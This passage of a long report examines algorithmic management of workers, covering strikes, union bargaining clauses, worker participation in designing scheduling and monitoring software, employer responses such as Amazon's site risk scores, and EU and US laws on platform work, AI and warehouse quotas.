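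The strike ended on 7 December after 17 days. A union spokesperson told The New Daily (2024) that the deal "breaks the link" between measuring speed and automatic punishment. The *Melbourne South Regional Distribution Centre Enterprise Agreement 2024* (Fair Work Commission, 2024) has a clause headed "Productivity, Performance and Accuracy". According to Retail World's *Woolworths DCs reopen following strike* (2024), the deal addressed concerns about performance metrics, and the company said the agreements still ensured efficient operation.

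By the union's description, Woolworths can keep measuring speed, and the word "automatic" leaves room for a manager to discipline a slow worker after looking into the reasons. The strike seems to have changed how the company could use the data but not whether it collected them. That change could still allow a picker delayed by a flat battery to explain the delay and avoid a warning.

Critics on the left disagreed about whether this was a victory. In the World Socialist Web Site article *Australia*, Scott (2024) called the union's claim a fraud and objected that workers had had no chance to examine the agreement. The socialist paper Red Flag considered the outcome a partial win, because management had negotiated after describing the Framework as non-negotiable. The union announced that workers had voted to accept the offer, while Woolworths Group said that the unions had endorsed it and that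 staff votes were still to come.

The strikers had a good deal of leverage. The Albany Advertiser reports that the strike cost Woolworths A$95 million in earnings and A$240 million in food sales, up from a first estimate of A$140 million. Woolworths Group's *Half-Year Results Announcement* (2025) shows that earnings in Australian food fell 12.8%, or roughly A$200 million, so the strike accounts for nearly half of the fall. A full-time striker who missed 12 weekday shifts of 7.6 hours lost about A$3,500, even at the A$38 an hour the union was asking for. For 1,500 people that is A$5.2 million, about one-eighteenth of the earnings the company lost to the strike.

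Few groups of workers can do that much damage so easily. Four warehouses supplied shops across two states and Canberra, the strike fell just before Christmas, and groceries run out within days. The staff of one shop or call centre could not empty shelves like this. The strikers wanted both higher pay and an end to the Framework, so the outcome also doesn't show whether they would have stayed out for 17 days over the Framework alone.

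### Bargaining before the software arrives

The Woolworths workers fought a system already in use, whereas UNITE HERE, the main hotel workers' union in North America, has tried to join the discussion earlier. In September 2026 it published a report on its approach with the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation. *UNITE HERE report shows workers can take on tech giants and win* (Harrison, 2026) summarises the report for People's World, a pro-union outlet, so this is a union's account of its own successes, retold by a sympathetic source.

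Hotel housekeepers used to work from a paper list, choosing their own route and mixing lighter rooms with heavier ones. Then an app began assigning them one room at a time. It put important guests' rooms first wherever they were, so housekeepers pushed heavy carts back down corridors they had just left. As with Amazon's staffing software, part of the harm came from walking that the program did not count.

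In 2018, when contracts covering nearly 100,000 hotel workers were about to expire, the union demanded a right to bargain over technology during a contract. Under the language it won, a hotel company must give up to six months' notice of new technology, explain what it does, and negotiate before using it. The clause covers software that changes jobs as well as machines that replace them. A right to bargain suits software better than a list of banned products would, because an app can change in a week, long before a multi-year contract expires. The union says about 25% of its members had such rights by the end of 2019 and about two-thirds have them now.

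In the report's examples, workers gained more than notice. Housekeepers in Las Vegas collected their own data and won back the right to plan their rooms. Delivery drivers at a large technology company turned a monitoring system into a safety programme that replaced discipline with coaching and joint reviews of routes. This shifted the monitoring from evaluative to developmental, which people accepted more readily in experiments.

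A union naturally publicises its successes, and the report does not compare hotels that have the clause with similar ones that lack it. The clause also requires the company to negotiate but not to agree, so its value depends on whether the union could make a refusal expensive. According to the union's former president, technology was the last issue settled both in Las Vegas, where workers were preparing to strike, and in a 2018 strike at the Marriott hotel chain. That suggests the companies expected the clause to cost them something. In some European countries, works councils, which employees elect, have comparable rights by law.

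Other unions are making similar demands. In September 2026 Australian transport workers went on strike for 24 hours. The Transport Workers' Union's *Largest ever road transport strikes for a fair future* lists pay and job security first among the strike's aims, which also include consultation and retraining when companies introduce new technology.

### What American contracts contain

Hertel-Fernandez and the polling company YouGov surveyed 1,634 American union members in January and February 2025, and the Washington Center for Equitable Growth published the results in March 2026. Of the members surveyed, 38% said their contract had at least one clause on automated management or surveillance, and 42% did not know whether it had one. Even if everyone who gave a definite answer was right, the share with such a clause could be anywhere from 38% to 80%.

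The most common clause, reported by 23% of members, required the employer to notify workers before introducing new tools. Only 18% reported a right to an explanation of how the employer uses the data, and 12% a right to correct errors. Most members with any protection had just one or two clauses.

Members in finance and information were among the most likely to report the clauses, while those in retail and education were among the least likely, even though retail workers report above-average monitoring. The clauses do not seem to be spreading steadily. Among members with contracts from 2021 or earlier, 51% reported one, compared with 23% for contracts from 2022 and 36% for those from 2024 or 2025. Members whose union had prepared to strike were about 7 percentage points more likely to report a clause, as were those whose union had invited members to bargaining sessions.

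Members with such clauses more often agreed that they understood how tracking affected their job and had meaningful input into technology at work, though this depended on the kind of clause.

| Clause | Linked to understanding the tracking | Linked to having input |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before new tools | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation of how the employer uses the data | Yes | Yes |
| Right to correct the data | Yes | Yes |
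| Right to dispute decisions based on the data | Yes | No |
| Access to the data | No | Yes |
| Limits on what the employer collects | No | No |

A limit on data collection may still protect workers without their noticing, because the data is never gathered. The right to dispute a decision applies after the employer has chosen the system, which may be why that right is not associated with workers feeling they have input.

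Hertel-Fernandez does not claim that the clauses caused the differences. A member who goes to meetings is more likely to know what is in the contract and more likely to feel heard, whatever it contains. The survey included no question about whether the clauses led to slower targets or fewer warnings. About a quarter of members understood the tools but felt they had no say over them.

### Protests without a contract

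Most people who work through apps have no union and no contract to which a clause could be added. *Resilience through resistance*, by Williams and Rani, two researchers at the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, combines earlier studies with ILO surveys from 2017 to 2023. It cites a count of more than 1,938 protests by ride-hailing, delivery and courier workers in 57 countries between 2017 and 2022. In an earlier analysis of the same data, the most common form of protest was the "log-off", in which workers turn off the app together.

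In the surveys, only about 8.9% of app-based taxi drivers and 3.4% of delivery workers had taken part in any group action. Among taxi drivers, the share ranged from 33.3% in Morocco and 28.6% in Chile to 0.5% in Mexico and none in Uganda. Most participants wanted higher pay, and some wanted changes to bonus rules or an end to sudden account closures. About two-thirds said they had not yet achieved their aims.

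Platforms can easily discourage protest by closing workers' accounts. In the surveys, 19% of taxi drivers and 15% of delivery workers had had an account closed for any reason. Williams and Rani suggest that this threat, along with weak bargaining power, helps explain the low participation in protests and their low success. The surveys cannot confirm this, because they recruited drivers at places such as petrol stations and airports and so missed people who had already lost access.

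Platform workers use private tactics more often than protests, and platforms counter both. Some online workers in poorer countries use software that hides their location to get better-paid tasks reserved for workers in richer countries, and some sell the accounts they create this way. When a platform closes a sold account, the buyer bears the whole loss. Dasgupta and colleagues similarly found that platforms' measures against some couriers' tricks burdened everyone.

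Geography also affects workers' leverage. Taxi drivers and couriers in one city can stop its deliveries for an evening, whereas a freelance designer competes with people on other continents. Scattered workers have still won small changes, as when workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk used an online forum to organise letters to Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive. The campaign changed their default payment method from cheque to direct deposit. In Spain, trade unions and the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway agreed to set up a joint "Algorithm Commission". Williams and Rani find more of these agreements in Europe, where unions and labour law are stronger.

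### How employers respond

An employer that expects organised resistance can make concessions, argue its case, work against the organisers, or dispute the facts. In November 2026, the New Zealand retailer The Warehouse denied a union's claim that it monitored toilet use at its depots (Tilo, 2026, *The Warehouse denies union claims of toilet monitoring at depots*). A contractual right to an explanation of the tracking would help workers settle such disputes.

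A 2025 paper in the sociology journal Socius describes how Amazon eased its algorithmic discipline as a concession to workers at its warehouse in Bessemer, Alabama, before they voted on unionising in 2021. They did not vote the union in, then or in a rerun of the election. Many other things could have decided the result, so there is no proof that the easing swayed anyone. But the strictness of the system was a choice that management could reverse when it wanted to, so workers who want a lasting change would need it in writing.

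In documents from a labour case in British Columbia between Amazon and the Canadian union Unifor, Amazon describes a tool called Atlas (unrelated to Dollar General's scheduling program) as a framework for evaluating workforce issues, "labour union targets" and labour threats. Novara Media's *Amazon ‘Uses AI in Warehouses to Predict Whether Workers Will Join Unions’* (2026) reports that each warehouse gets a score from 100 to 900, with lower scores meaning higher risk, and is placed in one of five tiers. The top-risk tier contained two British warehouses and 14 in the United States and Canada. According to the documents, managers can use the tiers to make staffing decisions and "mitigate risks".

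The British union GMB went further and accused Amazon of using "Orwellian" AI tools to spy on workers, but the passages of the document that Novara Media quotes are about how Amazon rates its sites and do not mention AI. Amazon denies using Atlas to counter union activity. It says that the tool works only at building level, that the company does not track individuals' opinions or union membership, and that the scores help it see where staff need more support.

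The documents support Amazon's first point, since the scores are for warehouses. Its denial about unions is harder to reconcile with a document that lists "labour union targets" and treats a high score as better. But a site score could also help Amazon fix whatever workers are angry about, which is one way to reduce the risk of a strike.

*Amazon's Organizing Map* (Press, 2026), a labour journalist's account of the same documents, shows that the score is called a "Labor Continuity Score" and that Amazon listed workers' complaints beside it. The data are from 2024. The complaints listed for a warehouse in Riverside, California, were about the rates for stowing and picking goods, and those for Bessemer were about weekly shifts and attendance. Riverside had the lowest score in the second-highest risk tier, 223, and workers there have since walked out three times. One site is not enough to show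 that the scores predict walkouts. That would require comparing walkouts across every tier, including the warehouses that Amazon thought were safe.

Amazon's analysis also drew on its internal feedback system, where comments were mostly negative in every region. Workers who learn that the company studies their complaints as signs of labour risk may stop complaining, and Amazon would then see fewer complaints even though workers were no happier. Some workers might instead complain more, hoping that a low score would get them a concession.

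The strongest evidence of a campaign against a union is the labour board's ruling in the British Columbia case, as Press reports it. Unifor began organising a warehouse in Delta, near Vancouver, in 2023. In February 2024 Amazon sent a team of managers from elsewhere, who questioned workers one by one and phoned absent staff for "wellness checks". Amazon said the team was there to deal with workplace concerns, but the board found that the union drive was a factor in sending the team and that the calls were meant to tell employees about the drive.

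The board also found that Amazon had tried to enlarge the workforce to dilute support for the union. Managers discussed sending 400,000 extra items through the warehouse to justify 50 new hires. If 220 of 400 workers have signed union cards, for example, hiring 50 people who have not signed lowers the union's share from 55% to 49%.

The ruling establishes what Amazon did at Delta, but it does not establish that a score prompted those actions. The historian Benjamin Fong, who wrote about the documents before Press did, notes that they do not show how Amazon deploys its employee relations staff in response to the risks it identifies.

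## What happens when workers help design the system

A union contract usually limits what an employer may do with a system. Workers who help design the system can also influence what it records and optimises. How much resistance this removes depends on why workers were resisting and how much influence they get.

### Four levels of influence

An employer planning to install a system, such as warehouse software that moves packers between areas during the shift, can inform workers about it, consult them, give them a veto or let them help set its objective.

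| Level | Example | Resistance it could remove |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | The company explains what the software records and who sees it | Suspicion of uses the company does not intend |
| Consulted | Packers point out that the next area is four minutes' walk away | Recommendations that are wrong or needlessly hard to follow |
| Veto | Packers' representatives refuse the software unless it keeps no individual rates | Fear that managers will use the data to punish people |
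| Setting the objective | Packers and managers agree that the software should count every move as a cost | Moves that save head office money at the packers' expense |

Informing workers about a system does not by itself change a bad rule, and Turkish metalworkers who understood their systems reported more pressure than those who did not. Consulting workers can improve the software, but the company is free to ignore their advice. A veto lets workers' representatives withhold consent until the company accepts their conditions. In Germany, a company needs its works council's approval for technical systems that can monitor performance. The CHRO Association's guide for employers, *A Toolkit for Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (2026), calls this "a veto, not just a voice".

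Workers can block a design more easily than they can write a better one. To change what the software minimises, they need to understand it and take part while that is still being decided. Even then, some resistance would remain, because none of the four levels changes how head office judges floor managers.

### A simulated system in three German firms

*Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) describes an OECD laboratory experiment that tested consultation in three German manufacturing firms. Workers used a simulated algorithmic management system whose design could be changed in ways that affected both the firm's productivity and their job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives discussed the design and agreed on one that, in their judgement, kept the productivity gains for the firm and improved job quality for the workers.

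A simulation suits this kind of discussion because it costs little to change, whereas a company that has already installed a system may have to pay the vendor for every change. The experiment is good evidence that staff and managers can find a design that both prefer, even though Edwards's theory of conflict at work suggests they would reach deadlock.

The evidence on productivity is weaker, because the "win-win" is based partly on the participants' own opinions. Suppose a firm makes 100 parts an hour without the software and expects 110 with the vendor's design. After consultation, everyone agrees on a gentler version that they sincerely think will produce 109. If it produces 104, the firm gets less than half of the expected gain. People who have just negotiated a compromise may also be inclined to think well of it.

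The experiment did not test a lasting deployment, so it cannot show whether the agreed design would last through a rush of orders or a change of plant manager. Aloisi and De Stefano's summary, that consultation improved job quality without reducing productivity, therefore overstates the result. The firms also had works councils, so their managers were probably used to negotiating with staff. Milanez recommends repeating the experiment with more participants and in other sectors and countries.

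### Turning preferences into numbers

Workers can help set an objective function only if someone translates what they want into a form a program can use. *Participatory Algorithmic Management for Worker Well-Being* (Lee, Nigam and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to do this for shift schedules. Lee also led the 2015 study of Uber and Lyft drivers.

The researchers first interviewed nine shift workers and two scheduling managers in fast food, retail and health care. Every workplace took account of workers' availability, but workers often had no way to say which of their available hours they preferred. Those who knew the scheduling manager could mention their preferences in conversation and sometimes got better shifts, but workers in larger workplaces might never meet that manager.

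Lee and colleagues then built a web tool that collects three kinds of information from each worker, the first of which is about tasks. The worker selects the tasks that apply to their job, answers nine questions about how each task affects them, such as how much stress, physical risk and autonomy it involves, and ranks the tasks. This method works well when people already know what they like.

The tool collects the other two kinds, preferences about schedules and beliefs about fair ways to share out shifts, in four steps:

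1. The worker chooses the features that matter, such as a shift's length or finishing time, and states how important each one is.
2. The worker chooses between pairs of hypothetical alternatives.
3. The software estimates from those choices how much weight the worker gives to each feature.
4. The worker checks the stated weights against the estimated ones, sees how accurate the model is, and looks at a sample list of alternatives in the order the model would put them.

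Comparing pairs of shifts helps people who have not yet worked out what they want, and their choices show how much each preference matters to them. Suppose a worker who needs the money values each hour of a shift at one point but dislikes finishing at 10 p.m. If the worker chooses four hours ending at 6 p.m. over six hours ending at 10, the penalty for the late finish is more than two points. If the worker would choose eight hours ending at 10 over the same four hours, the penalty is less than four points. If the worker would still choose the four hours over seven hours ending at 10, the penalty is between three and four points.

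A scheduling program can use these weights by adding a third term to the costs it minimises:

$$\min \;\; \sum_{e}\sum_{s} w\,h_s\,x_{es} \;+\; p\sum_{t} u_t \;-\; \lambda\sum_{e}\sum_{s} v_{es}\,x_{es}$$

$$\text{where}\quad v_{es} = \sum_{j} \beta_{ej}\,f_{js}$$

The first two terms are the wages and the penalty for understaffing, as in the standard model. In the new term, $f_{js}$ is the amount of feature $j$ (such as length) in shift $s$, and $\beta_{ej}$ is the weight that employee $e$ gives to that feature. The weighted sum of the features, $v_{es}$, is how many points the shift is worth to that employee. The number $\lambda$ is how many dollars the company will pay to give its staff one more point.

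Suppose the shop has to fill two six-hour shifts, one ending at 6 p.m. and the other at 10. If a late finish subtracts 3.5 points for the worker in the example, the early shift is worth 6 points to them and the late one 2.5. A colleague who studies during the day prefers working late and values the early shift at 6 points and the late one at 7. Giving the first worker the early shift and the student the late one yields 13 points, while the reverse yields 8.5. Both schedules cost the same in wages, so a program with only the first two terms might choose either. With any positive $\lambda$, it chooses the one both workers prefer.

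When the better schedule costs more, the choice depends on $\lambda$, the amount the company will pay per point. At $2 a point, it would pay up to $9 in extra wages to gain those 4.5 points. If $\lambda$ is zero, the workers' answers have no effect. Workers who supply the weights but have no say over $\lambda$ therefore don't decide how much their preferences count.

Workers could also game the weights, as they can other data, by exaggerating how much they dislike late finishes to get fewer of them. The program could limit this by giving everyone the same total number of points, but then a parent who cannot find evening childcare would have no more claim on the early shift than someone who just likes quiet evenings.

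This is why Lee and colleagues also ask workers about fairness. They distinguish equality, which gives everyone the same share; equity, which rewards contribution; and need, which puts people in the hardest circumstances first. A program could apply equality by limiting the difference in late shifts between workers, and need by using a larger $\lambda$ for the parent.

Twenty-five shift workers used the tool to build models, and three scheduling managers gave their views on the results. The study shows that workers can build such models, but the models had not yet been used to write schedules, so it did not test whether those schedules would make anyone better off. Gap's trial is somewhat encouraging, because steadier shifts went with higher productivity.

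### A works council and the motion sensors

Worker participation often starts after a company has chosen the software. In *Between control and participation*, Krzywdzinski, Schneiß and Sperling (2024) studied a German logistics company with more than 10,000 employees, which they call LogisticsCorp. It had begun using fixed sensors and sensors worn by workers, each recording 3,000 to 4,000 data points a second. Software classified the data into movements such as walking, lifting and bending, then calculated figures such as waiting times and walking distances.

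The works council used its right of approval. Its IT committee examined the software, and the supplier commissioned a report from an independent data protection officer. The company tried the system at four sites, each with the consent of the local works council, before management and the works councils signed an agreement. The agreement let workers refuse to take part, required the data to stay anonymous, and barred the company from taking measurements during breaks or using the system to monitor individuals. Without the agreement, the company could technically have used the software to monitor people in real time.

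The negotiations, along with talks with local managers, also shaped head office's goals. Krzywdzinski and colleagues distinguish "workforce-oriented" goals, such as finding unused minutes in people's working time, from "process-oriented" goals, such as finding bottlenecks and machine faults. The company's central production managers adopted process-oriented goals and did not push for individual monitoring, fixed targets for higher output or job cuts.

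Participation also helped the company. Process engineers said that when workers distrusted a measurement or had not heard about it in advance, some refused to wear the devices, removed sensors or deliberately worked slowly. Such input distortion would have made the data useless. Before deciding what to measure, the engineers also surveyed workers about awkward workstations, machine problems and waiting times.

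Even so, workers repeatedly called themselves "lab rats" and doubted that the company would keep its promise. The information they received was technical and hard to follow. Management and the works council eventually calmed the criticism, but workers accepted the system mainly because they trusted the works council and their shift leaders. Few understood why the company needed the measurements.

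Krzywdzinski and colleagues conclude that the system still took power away from workers, although management had not set out to watch them. Under older methods such as lean production, workers helped to find improvements on the shop floor, often with a stopwatch. With this system, process engineers, data scientists and local managers interpreted the data. As the company holds more of this knowledge centrally, it needs workers less to solve problems, and their jobs become less varied.

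Anonymity also has a limit, because the company expected to use its best sites' figures to set targets for the others. If the best site needs 40 seconds for a step that takes 50 elsewhere, the other sites may have to speed up, even though no manager has seen any individual's data. The company also shared how the best sites worked, so the others might reach 40 seconds through a better layout. It would only become clear later whether they did that or simply worked harder.

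The study covers one company. The 16 formal interviews were with managers, engineers and data scientists, while the researchers spoke to workers informally during two days on the shop floor. The evidence is therefore stronger on the negotiations than on how the jobs changed. A workforce without a works council would probably have gained less.

### Agreements in telecoms and IT

Works councils in telecoms and IT have had time to go beyond agreements on single systems. At Deutsche Telekom, management and the group-wide works council have signed several agreements on digital technology since 2016. Haipeter et al. (2024) describe how this work produced a manifesto on AI, a digital roadmap, and a new "agile" form of agreement on IT systems. The CHRO Association's employers' toolkit similarly advises writing agreements for categories of AI use, so that they still apply when companies replace individual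 tools.

*Building Worker Voice and Power in AI Decisions* (2026) compares works councils' attempts to influence AI tools at three German information and communications companies and investigates what enables workers to gain a voice. The same national law covers all three companies, so differences in the councils' influence must have other causes.

In *Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management*, Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues (2025) suggest that negotiation works better where employers cannot easily avoid it (for example, by outsourcing the jobs), where workers have strong collective rights or are well organised, and where their representatives also defend people in the least secure jobs. They put most weight on collective voice for algorithmic management. But they found many of their cases through conferences on the subject and recommendations from people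 working on it, which favours places where negotiation achieved something.

Workers can also influence these systems without a right of approval. *Negotiating limits on algorithmic management in digitalised services* compares contact centres at similar telecoms companies in Germany and Norway. In both countries, worker representatives protected staff's privacy and discretion when the companies used remote monitoring and workforce management software, but they relied on different institutional powers.

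Agreements on AI are still rare but becoming more common. In a German survey of companies, *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace*, four firms had a specialised AI agreement in 2024 and 31 had one in 2025. Part of that increase may be due to differences in which firms answered. The count shows how often companies negotiate but is weak evidence of what workers gain, because an agreement may be strict or almost empty.

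### Where participation changed little

Sweden should be a favourable place for workers to influence software. About 70% of employees belong to a union, collective agreements cover more than 90%, and the law gives local union representatives the right to be involved in major decisions. Swedish unions have also traditionally welcomed new technology. For *Algorithmic Management*, Håkansta, Lind and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 people in warehousing, retail and transport between March and May 2024, and found that workers' influence varied greatly between the three sectors.

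Warehouse workers said their local union had little power over how the work was done. They described unsustainable workloads, arbitrary discipline, and conflicts with management and with each other. In transport, most workers were resigned to the software. Many worked for subcontractors and used a system that belonged to another company. A right to negotiate with their own employer was of little use to them, because that employer could not change the system or the goals it optimized for.

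Representatives achieved more in shops, where they raised concerns about particular features and pressed employers to carry out risk assessments. Staff did not object to systems they saw as helpful tools. But workers on insecure contracts were reluctant to complain because they feared losing the extra shifts they needed. A consultation that relies on people speaking up will tend to miss these workers, although scheduling software affects them most directly.

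The sample is small, and all but one of the 16 workers were also union representatives, who may notice problems that colleagues overlook. They also had reason to emphasize the union's influence, which makes their reports that it was weak in the warehouses more believable. A European centre-left think tank commissioned the study.

### Consultation that stops at the managers

Far more firms say they consult workers than have agreements like these. In the OECD's survey, 63% of managers said their firm consulted workers or their representatives about algorithmic management. TUAC, which represents unions at the OECD, notes in *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025) that these consultations were mainly with managers rather than other workers. Research by Rani, reported in Esade's *Under pressure from the algorithm*, found that employers commonly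 adopt such systems with little consultation of staff or unions. The survey result and Rani's finding can both be true if firms count talking to managers as consultation.

Consulting floor managers is still useful because they often know facts that the software lacks. But they are less likely than workers to mention the travel or childcare problems a schedule causes, and they may want the data for the purpose workers fear. A survey of who attended and whether the design changed afterwards would be more informative than the 63% figure.

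Some evidence suggests that wider consultation helps. The OECD's *AI and work* reports surveys in which both training and worker consultation were associated with better outcomes for workers, and TUAC cites Nordic evidence that the harms are smaller where workers have substantial influence over company decisions. The CHRO Association reports higher acceptance and smoother workflows where works councils helped introduce AI. These are correlations, and firms that treat their staff well may also consult them more. Still, unions and an employers' group agree that consultation helps.

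In the United States, most workers have no union or elected body for the company to consult. TechEquity's *Take the Mic* (2025) describes unions as the most effective channel for worker input and explores other mechanisms for workers without one. A company could, for example, choose staff at random for a design panel and pay them for their time. This would bring in some people who would never volunteer, but the panel would have no power if the company ignored its advice.

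### When workers disagree

Another objection is that workers want different things. A student wants evenings, a parent wants school hours, and someone paying off a debt wants as many hours as possible. If a company builds one model from its staff's average preferences, it may satisfy nobody. For example, if five people want four-hour shifts and five want eight-hour shifts, the average is a six-hour shift, which none of them asked for.

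Individual models avoid this problem, and differences in what workers want can then make scheduling easier. In the shop example, the program could please both workers only because one of them liked late shifts. Scheduling is harder when everyone wants the same thing, such as Saturday night off. Somebody then has to work that shift, and workers may disagree about whether to take turns, reward long service or favour people with children.

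Workers' preferences over shifts conflict whether or not they help design the system. A manager who writes the schedule already settles these conflicts, sometimes in favour of the staff they know best, and a program that counts only wages settles them arbitrarily. If the rule is explicit, workers can argue about it and vote to change it. However, a model of a person's preferences may reveal their health, debts or family life to the employer, so workers would need an assurance that the company uses it only for scheduling.

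### Consent to closer monitoring

The most serious objection to participation is that it may help an employer get workers to consent to monitoring they would otherwise have resisted. The LogisticsCorp case partly supports this. Management needed workers to wear the sensors, the works council helped to reassure them, and most accepted the system without understanding it. Workers accept developmental monitoring more readily than evaluative monitoring, so a company that first promises "process improvement" may meet little opposition when it later wants more data.

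Defenders of participation can reply that, in return, the agreement at LogisticsCorp banned individual monitoring, and every worker could refuse the sensors. Consent means more when people can refuse without being punished. If the company had installed the system without an agreement, it would have had the same sensors with fewer limits. Krzywdzinski and colleagues also criticise the centralising of knowledge, which a better agreement could address by letting workers help interpret the data.

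The dispute therefore depends on what would have happened without participation. Workers gained from negotiating if the employer would have installed the sensors anyway, but they may have given up more than they got if their refusal would have stopped the project. The LogisticsCorp case alone cannot settle this, because nobody observed the company without its works council.

A comparison of many firms could provide better evidence. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker voice and AI adoption* describes a project that combines German companies' administrative records with new employer surveys to find out how works councils affect which AI systems firms adopt and how they use them. If firms with works councils monitor individuals more than similar firms without them, the objection will look much stronger. The comparison will need care, since employees may be more likely to elect a works council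 where monitoring is already a problem.

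## Workers' legal rights over scheduling and monitoring software

Workers without a union or works council depend on the law for any control over the software used to manage them. Legislators have created six main kinds of rights: notice of the software, access to its data, human review of its decisions, limits on targets, consultation, and predictable hours. A worker's rights depend on the country, the job and sometimes the type of software.

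### Three EU laws and the gap between them

Three EU laws deal with algorithmic management, but an ordinary employee can fall outside the useful parts of all three. The Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers people who work through digital platforms such as delivery apps. The AI Act, also from 2024, treats some AI systems used to recruit or manage workers as high-risk. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 governs the use of personal data.

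| Law | Whom it covers | What it gives workers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform Work Directive | People who work through platforms | Human review, information, consultation, bans on collecting some data | Everyone else |
| AI Act | People managed by high-risk AI systems | Notice before use, human oversight | Software that is not AI |
| GDPR | Anyone whose personal data an organisation uses | Access to the data, protection from some automated decisions | Whether targets and schedules are fair |

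Suppose the picker delayed by a jammed conveyor works for a supermarket chain in the EU. A simple program flags the low rate, and a floor manager signs a warning. The chain employs the picker directly, so the directive does not apply. The program only does arithmetic, so it probably does not count as AI. Under the GDPR, the picker can obtain the scans and have inaccurate ones corrected, but these scans are accurate. The GDPR's protection against automated decisions covers only those based solely on software, and a manager signed the warning.

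A manager's signature may not always take a decision outside the GDPR's protection against solely automated decisions. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A court might treat a performance score the same way where managers nearly always follow it. Even then, a system can comply with data protection rules and still impose unreasonable targets or unfair schedules, as Aloisi and De Stefano point out.

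The European Commission accepts that legal coverage of algorithmic management is incomplete. According to Paulic's *Algorithmic management at work*, it told the European Parliament that the GDPR and the AI Act each cover these systems partially, and that member states may adopt rules that protect workers better.

Stan (2026), in *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*, reports that most of the tools in the OECD's employer survey are not AI. The survey found that 67% of US firms used software to sanction workers, compared with 4% in Europe, and Stan attributes this difference to the law. That is plausible, but the AI Act is unlikely to be the reason if it does not cover most of the tools. Older laws on dismissal and works councils are more likely explanations, though the survey cannot show which of them matters.

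### Notice and access to data

The AI Act requires employers to inform workers before using a high-risk system and to ensure human oversight. *Towards a quality jobs act* (Pape, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, explains that employers have few other duties under the AI Act and that the systems' suppliers have more.

Employers and workers disagree about how much workers are told about digital technologies at work. According to the European Parliament's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), more than half of employers and managers say they have informed staff. Fewer than half of workers say they have been informed, and only 18% report a detailed explanation. The answers may differ because employers count a paragraph in a staff handbook as notice, even if workers never read it.

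Access to their personal data could replace some of the records workers keep to defend themselves, such as the notebooks some Amazon workers use to explain idle time. But the GDPR gives an employer a month to answer an access request, and a worker may have to respond to a warning before then.

Workers have no reason to hide data that employers are banned from using. Privacy International explains that under the Platform Work Directive, platforms may not process data on workers' emotional state or personal beliefs, or collect data when workers are off the job. The AI Act bans systems that infer any worker's emotions from biometric data, such as the voice, except for medical or safety reasons. This restricts some of the sentiment analysis used in call centres, but probably not software that infers mood from a written transcript.

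### Human review

MindLounge's *Is the algorithm your boss?* (2026) imagines a courier whose app tells her it has restricted her account for breaking platform rules. It does not name the rule, and she has nobody to ask. Under the Platform Work Directive, a person must make such a decision, and the platform must give its reasons in writing. If she asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply, and the reviewers must have the competence and authority to change the result.

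These rights would meet one demand of the drivers who protested against sudden account closures. They would also help a warehouse worker whose manager leaves false idle time on their record out of dislike, but only if someone other than that manager did the review. Aloisi and De Stefano therefore call for independent human review for all employees.

EU member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into national law. A courier in a country that missed the deadline generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private platform. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and in some cases the courier can claim damages from the state.

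Workers must also be able to identify a decision before they can ask for human review of it. Wang (2026), in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, describes freelancers on marketplaces such as Taskrabbit and Upwork who stay on the site but gradually receive fewer invitations from clients. Search rankings and ratings influence who gets offers, so a freelancer can lose most of their income without the platform closing their account. Wang asks whether workers and regulators will see such decisions clearly enough to challenge them.

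Legal scholars disagree about how much to rely on human decisions. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Regulating AI at Work* (2026) recommends banning automated dismissal in all circumstances. Adams-Prassl (2025), whose team's proposals influenced the Platform Work Directive, has asked whether a right to a human decision should exist at all. One reason for doubt is that a person can make worse decisions than the software, as most judges did when they overrode a bail algorithm. Another is that reviewers may have too little time. A reviewer who has to clear 200 flags in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each, which is hardly enough to find out whether a conveyor jammed.

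### Limits on targets

Some US states limit the quotas that employers can set for warehouse workers. California's Assembly Bill 701, in force since 2022, requires large warehouse employers to give workers a written description of each quota and of the penalty for missing it. A quota may not prevent workers from taking meal and rest breaks, using the bathroom (including reasonable time to walk there) or following safety rules. Workers who believe a quota has prevented any of these can request their own speed data for the past 90 days. By 2024, Minnesota, New York, Oregon and Washington had passed similar laws.

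A picker who trusted a law requiring employers to leave time for breaks and safety would have less reason to hide a bathroom trip by opening a menu screen. But the law does not set a maximum speed, so an employer can still demand a very fast pace within those limits.

Employers can also dispute whether they have a quota. In 2024 California's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon appealed and denied having fixed quotas. If that argument succeeded, the law would not cover targets that depend on colleagues' speed, which are the hardest for workers to predict.

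In 2025, California's legislature passed a wider bill, the "No Robo Bosses Act". It would have required employers in every industry to give notice of automated decision systems and barred them from relying solely on these systems to discipline or dismiss workers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, objecting that its notice requirements were too broad and would cover harmless tools.

The Platform Work Directive sets a looser limit, barring platforms from using automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers or endanger their health. Regulators and courts would have to decide what counts as "undue" and, for example, whether a delivery time that a courier can meet only by speeding breaks the rule.

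### Consultation

Spain has a law that covers the ordinary employees whom the Platform Work Directive leaves out. Since 2021, it has required companies in every sector to tell their works councils about the parameters and rules behind algorithms that affect working conditions or access to jobs. A works council could learn, for example, that a warehouse's rate includes time lost to conveyor jams, and press the company to change it. But the company can refuse, because the law gives the council only a right to information, whereas a German works council can withhold its approval.

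Consulting workers before installing monitoring technology could prevent reactions like those at LogisticsCorp, where some workers removed their sensors. Unions want workers everywhere to have the right to be consulted. Finunions, which represents Finnish unions in Brussels, says in *Algorithmic management is already part of everyday working life* (2026) that workers must have a say before new technology is introduced.

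To organise, platform workers first need a way to find each other. Pape notes that the Platform Work Directive requires platforms to let workers contact one another and their representatives. This could help couriers organise without relying on forums or chance meetings at restaurants, though workers who fear losing their accounts may avoid a channel the platform provides.

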